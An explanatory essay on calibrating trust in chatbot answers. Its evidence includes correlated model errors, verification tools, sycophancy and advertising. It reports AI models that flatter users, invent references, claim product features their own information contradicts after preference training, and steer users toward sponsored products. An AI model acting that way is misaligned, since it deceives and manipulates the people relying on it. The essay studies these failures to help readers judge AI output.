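Different models often make the same mistake, even on questions with several possible answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) likewise found that confident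 errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were right were sometimes outvoted.

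The man with the rash would therefore learn more from a pharmacist than from a second chatbot. The pharmacist can see his arm, while the second chatbot would have the same description as the first and probably much of the same training text.

### Friction only where it pays

All of these steps take time. A 30-second wait before each of 1,000 answers adds up to more than eight hours. Users may also abandon a system that keeps interrupting them, as Buçinca and colleagues warn. And they may reject good advice, as people did in Bo and colleagues' jar task when the AI withheld its conclusion, which becomes a bigger problem as advisers improve.

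Interrupting people only when a check is likely to be worthwhile would limit these drawbacks. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing functions in a small share of cases, chosen by predicting where the interruption would improve the decision. The prediction could use the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition.

One option is to interrupt the user only when two models disagree. She would see a single answer from her chatbot while a second model worked in the background. If each model had an error rate of 5% and their errors had a correlation of 0.25, the system would interrupt her on 71 of 1,000 answers, including 36 of her chatbot's 50 mistakes. A 30-second wait each time would take about 36 minutes in total. The other 14 mistakes would reach her without an interruption because the second model had made them too.

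*Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead proposes that the assistant intervene only when the user's trust rises above or falls below set thresholds. For example, if she has little trust and is likely to disregard the advice, the assistant gives her more information supporting its recommendation. This could bring her overall reliance closer to the right level, but trust alone doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. A better trigger would also take into account the chance of error and the stakes, so that the assistant interrupts her when she seems about to accept a doubtful answer about a drug dose.

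In Marsh's terms, selective friction makes a person briefly act as if her trust were below the threshold, without necessarily lowering her overall trust in the chatbot. In the meal experiment, people followed far fewer wrong suggestions with forcing than when the suggestion appeared at once. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing and 3.91 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

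But an interruption is useful only if the person can act on it. The word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help the students in Skitka's simulated flight. If a chatbot makes a woman wait before telling her what dose to take, it should also link to the official leaflet and show her the line about dosing. Otherwise she may wait 30 seconds and still take the wrong dose.

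## Where the distinctions fail for fluent generated text

A woman who asks a chatbot for dosing advice has to decide whether to believe the answer, often with little to go on except the text. With a human adviser, she could usually assume that someone who explains a subject well probably knows it, and that she can learn that one person's strengths and weaknesses. She could also assume that an adviser who tells her something false is either mistaken or lying, and that a warning about him probably comes from somebody else. The distinctions between trust, distrust and mistrust depend on these assumptions, all of which are less safe for text from a language model.

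### Good writing as evidence of knowledge

Bayes' rule shows how far a fluent answer should change a reader's mind:

odds that the answer is right after reading it = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(fluent | right) ÷ P(fluent | wrong)

Suppose a man at a party fluently explains how mortgages work. Suppose also that people who understand mortgages explain them fluently 90% of the time, and people who are bluffing do so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who first thought it 50% likely that the man understood mortgages should now think it 75% likely.

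If a chatbot is equally fluent when it is right and when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, so fluency should not change a reader's estimate that an answer is 95% likely to be right. Clumsiness could be more informative. If 2% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones were garbled, the reader should lower that estimate to 86% for a garbled answer but raise it only to 95.2% for a fluent one.

Readers respond to style anyway. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots felt confident even when their accuracy was low. Several explained that the answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

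Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could also search the web or use other chatbots.

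After adjustment for other factors, the odds that a participant agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The odds of agreeing with a right answer were also about 1.9 times as high, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth adds to over-reliance, but it seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, as one might expect of a cue unrelated to accuracy. If the chatbot had been nearly always right, the same style might have improved people's scores.

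### Ginger, chemotherapy and a verification button

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, studied how an AI assistant's conversational style affects belief in false health claims. They told 477 participants that the study was a test of a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a list, and the assistant replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was highly conversational with some participants and less so with others. Participants then rated the assistant's credibility.

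Liao and Sundar also varied what participants could do about their doubts. One group had no means of checking. Another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and a fourth could choose whether to click it.

People found the conversational assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. Chatty replies made people less likely to apply it. In an earlier abstract, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the extra trust to a sense of social presence, so the effect is more certain than its cause. The heuristic is a poor test of accuracy, because a machine that can't detect emotions, such as a pocket calculator, can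 still give correct answers.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that a warning icon wasn't enough to reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. People rarely opened links in earlier experiments, so this rate is comparatively high, but more than half still left a false health claim unchecked.

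People who chose to click the button may already have been more doubtful, although this can't explain the behaviour of those who were required to click it. A greater limitation is that every answer was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the button would have helped people keep their trust in a correct answer, which a good check should also do. The participants were also asking somebody else's question. A person with cancer might check more carefully, or might badly want to believe that ginger works.

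Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended mostly on the person. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on who checked. A verification button may therefore mainly serve people who would have checked anyway, unless the design makes everyone click it.

### One chatbot with many levels of ability

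Marsh suggests judging a party's competence by its record on similar tasks. That works for a pharmacist, who is unlikely to know all about one common painkiller and nothing about another. For a chatbot, it is much harder to tell which tasks are similar.

ScienceAlert mentions a *Nature Medicine* study in which chatbots by themselves could reach the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports a far worse result from an audit of free chatbots from February 2025. The wording of the audit's questions probably produced more errors than neutral wording would have. Both results could be correct, but neither would show how good a chatbot is at medicine in general.

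The wording of a false claim can affect whether a chatbot challenges it. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes research in which chatbots often failed to recognise false health claims written in confident medical language. Particle News' *Lancet study finds popular chatbots endorse harmful medical myths when phrased clinically* reports that the models failed to challenge about 9% of false claims in casual language and about 46% in clinical language. A woman who tested her chatbot on remedies she had heard about at work might find that it caught 10 out of 11 bad ones. If she then pasted in something that read like a hospital letter, which to her would be just another question about health, it might miss nearly half of the errors.

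Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that chatbots had previously answered badly, but newer models got most of them right. A user's experience of a chatbot can go out of date in the same way, because its maker can replace the model without changing the name. The researchers had to write new questions on which sources conflict or meet only some of the conditions. They kept one old question, which asked which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. It looked no harder than a question about a real fund, but no firm had made such a commitment, and the chatbot wrongly answered BlackRock.

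People in the experiment also rated how difficult each question was for the chatbot. Those who gave higher ratings were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. They gave their ratings after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already decided to disagree. But the result gives little reason to think people can tell where a chatbot is weak.

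Ability can also vary within a single answer. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* reports that none of the chatbots in the audit could produce a fully accurate list of references. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells the man with the rash that he has ringworm and should use an antifungal cream and not share towels, but then cites a study that doesn't exist. He will believe in the study if he trusts the whole answer, and lose the correct diagnosis and good advice if he rejects it all.

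Longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. A single figure for trust in the adviser, or even in the answer, is then too coarse for a reader to decide what to do about any particular claim.

### Neither mistaken nor lying

In Primiero and Kosolosky's account, the receiver of a false message has to decide whether it is an honest error or a lie. A study invented by a chatbot doesn't fit either description easily. The chatbot hasn't misread a real reference, and there may not have been anyone who meant to deceive the user.

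*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) discusses a third possibility. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Language models choose likely continuations of a text, so on this view they produce true and false sentences by the same process, without any concern for accuracy. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead people about what they are up to, and "soft" if not.

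Fisher broadly agrees with the comparison but says that something without a mind may be unable to be indifferent, or even to make a statement. When wind in the trees makes a "shhh" sound, it hasn't asked anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore asks only whether a system responds to a factual question with factual content without first assessing whether that content is true. Language models can do this, but suitable safeguards could stop them.

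Fisher's example is a question about John Major, a former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT produced a cheerful story with laughing onlookers and press photographers. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspects ChatGPT had begun to check its output. Two replies are weak evidence of this, because chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt, but they show that inventing a story wasn't inevitable.

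Other critics reject the comparison entirely. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that it has implausible implications and that calling chatbot output bullshit makes it harder to teach students to use AI well. In practice, people may take "indifferent to truth" to mean "uninformative". A tide table has no concern for the truth, yet sailors can safely rely on it. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, its answers are good evidence even if it is indifferent to truth.

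What matters to a user is how closely the text follows the information available to the model. There is some evidence that models have useful information about their own reliability. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, found that models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a measure of whether a model's claims follow its internal estimates:

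Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and explicit claim|

A model's "internal belief" is the probability it gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, and its claim is what it tells the user. The index is 1 if the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. It is 0 if the claims always match the beliefs or always contradict them, as a consistent liar's would. A model that sincerely reports a false belief gets a low score, so the index separates honest error from indifference.

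Liang and colleagues applied this to an AI shopping assistant. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, showed that it didn't, or did neither. They compared a small open model, Llama 3 8B, before and after training on human preferences, which rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed the product had the feature.

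| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, the share of replies that admitted this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

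The training would make the assistant's claims less informative to a shopper. Suppose the assistant knows whether the product has the feature, and the shopper thinks both possibilities equally likely. Before the training, a claim that the feature is there has a likelihood ratio of 87.5 ÷ 11.8, or 7.4, and should make the shopper 88% sure. Afterwards the ratio is 97.8 ÷ 67.9, or 1.4, and the shopper should be only 59% sure.

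The experiment used small models that are now old and were trained for a narrow goal. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading kinds of language became only about eight to ten percentage points more common. The experiment therefore can't show how indifferent to truth today's leading chatbots are. It does suggest that such indifference varies in degree and depends on training, rather than being a fixed property of all language models.

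It also showed why a detector of false statements may not be enough. "Paltering" means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After the training, paltering harmed shoppers' choices nearly twice as much as before, and more than unsupported claims did.

### Agreement as a source of error

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them regardless of the facts. Its mistakes depend partly on what the user already believes, so it can't be described as simply good or bad at a subject.

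Suppose the man with the rash asks, "It's my new washing powder, isn't it?", and the chatbot agrees 90% of the time when he is right and 60% of the time when he is wrong. If the chances were even beforehand, its agreement should make him only 60% sure. Now suppose he describes the rash without mentioning a theory, and the chatbot names the washing powder as the cause 90% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't. Starting from the same even odds, that answer should make him 90% sure.

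Following the advice to answer first and consult the AI afterwards may keep users from anchoring on the chatbot's answer. But if they type their own view into the chat, the chatbot may repeat it in more polished language. Users should therefore withhold their view until the chatbot has replied.

A false detail in the question can have a similar effect, even if the user has no opinion about it. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that one misleading phrase could prompt a confident but completely wrong answer.

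Sycophancy resembles an honest mistake in that it can occur without anyone wanting the user to be wrong. But unlike Bob's mistake about the train, its errors are biased towards whatever pleases the user. A company may also profit from satisfied users, at least until they discover the errors.

### Whose interests an answer serves

The earlier example of a chatbot recommending a sponsored brand of antifungal cream is imaginary, but chatbot advertising is now a large business. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the advertising programme reaches 89 countries and, by the end of August, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

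OpenAI selects advertisements separately from the system that writes the replies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated policies. OpenAI labels the advertisements, places them below the answer and states that they don't influence it. Anthropic promises to keep its chatbot Claude free of advertising. The paper found no documented commercial system that openly auctions space inside the generated text.

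If companies keep these promises, a user can ignore the advertisement and judge the answer on its merits. Battelle (2026) is less comfortable, noting in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI matches advertisements to the current conversation and past chats and has reserved the right to introduce other formats.

Experiments show what could happen if a company did steer the answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Addison Wu and colleagues, who nudged 23 leading models towards sponsored products. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, unsupported claims became more common, by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o mini and 27 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

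Every detail about the expensive flight could be correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that advertisements hidden in apparently neutral answers can likewise be accurate and still serve a commercial purpose the reader doesn't know about.

Marsh and Dibben's idea of distrust fits this situation well, because a passenger offered this flight has reason to expect someone to act against her interests. It also suggests a useful response, which is to ask for the options the seller would rather she didn't see. *Just Ask for a Table* tested prompts that users could add to their questions. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by an average factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two OpenAI models.

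However, this defence only helps people who suspect they need it, and a company determined to sell the expensive flight might find a way around it. But a commercial motive does not prove that a company will cheat. OpenAI also has a strong interest in giving reliable answers, and a user who assumes that every product in a reply is an advertisement will often be wrong.

### Warnings from the same model

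A chatbot's hedging relies on the model to detect mistakes that it may have made itself. Wording that matches the model's confidence can't solve this, because the model can be confident in something false.

Suppose a chatbot makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers. Its internal confidence is low in 30 of them, and it hedges 80% of those. The other 20 are misconceptions from its training text. Its confidence in these is as high as in its right answers, and it hedges 10% of each. It therefore hedges 26 of the 50 mistakes. Of the 24 it states plainly, 18 are misconceptions. A reader who has learned to be less careful with unhedged answers will be least prepared for these misconceptions.

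Asking "Are you sure?" might even make things worse, since a sycophantic chatbot could take it as disagreement and give up a right answer.

Another chatbot is only a partly independent check, as the research on shared errors showed. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more AI tools, including AI search summaries, were more accurate overall. The benefit was clear when the first chatbot was right, but other AI tools made no measurable difference when it was wrong. Visits to ordinary websites didn't clearly help either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions for which search results were misleading.

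A warning can be independent of the model's knowledge without being independent of the company's interests. A separate program might be very good at spotting false claims, but a company that earned money from sponsored answers would have little reason to make it flag false claims in those answers. The pharmacist also has a financial interest, because she sells antifungal cream, even though her knowledge doesn't come from the chatbot's training text.

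### What remains useful

The idea of mistrust still applies to fluent generated text, because it requires no theory about what goes on inside a model. If someone relies on a false claim or rejects a true one, their trust or lack of it was misplaced, whether the claim came from an error, a lie or indifference.

Untrust also remains possible if he applies it to single claims. He might accept that the patch is ringworm after comparing it with photographs, but read the packet before deciding how long to use the cream. He can't check every claim, though. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. The cooperation threshold rises with the risk, so he can use it to choose which claims to check.

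Distrust seems to apply better to companies and their purposes than to the text a chatbot generates. The man can reasonably ask who gains if he buys a certain brand, but asking whether the chatbot wishes him ill probably won't help him.

The best reply to this is that it excuses the models too easily. Liang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an AI system as an agent, with an "effective belief" in how it represents the world and an "effective intent" in the outcomes it favours. Their shopping assistant often described a product as having a feature when its own information showed otherwise, in a way that pleased the shopper. Primiero and Kosolosky apply two categories to machines, deliberate design and malfunction. This behaviour fits neither, because it can arise without anyone wanting the deception, and the training did what it was designed to do. An honest company might not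 know about it. Even so, a shopper who has seen the figures has good grounds to distrust the assistant itself.

This reply is right that distrust of a model can make sense even when its maker is honest, but the figures support distrust of only some of what the model tells the shopper. After the training, the assistant said a feature was missing in 25.8% of the cases where it was missing and 1.2% of the cases where it was present. The likelihood ratio is 21.5, so a shopper who began with even odds should be about 96% sure that a feature is missing when the assistant says it is. She can believe the assistant if it says the cheapest phone doesn't support 5G, but if it says the phone does, she should check the specification before buying.
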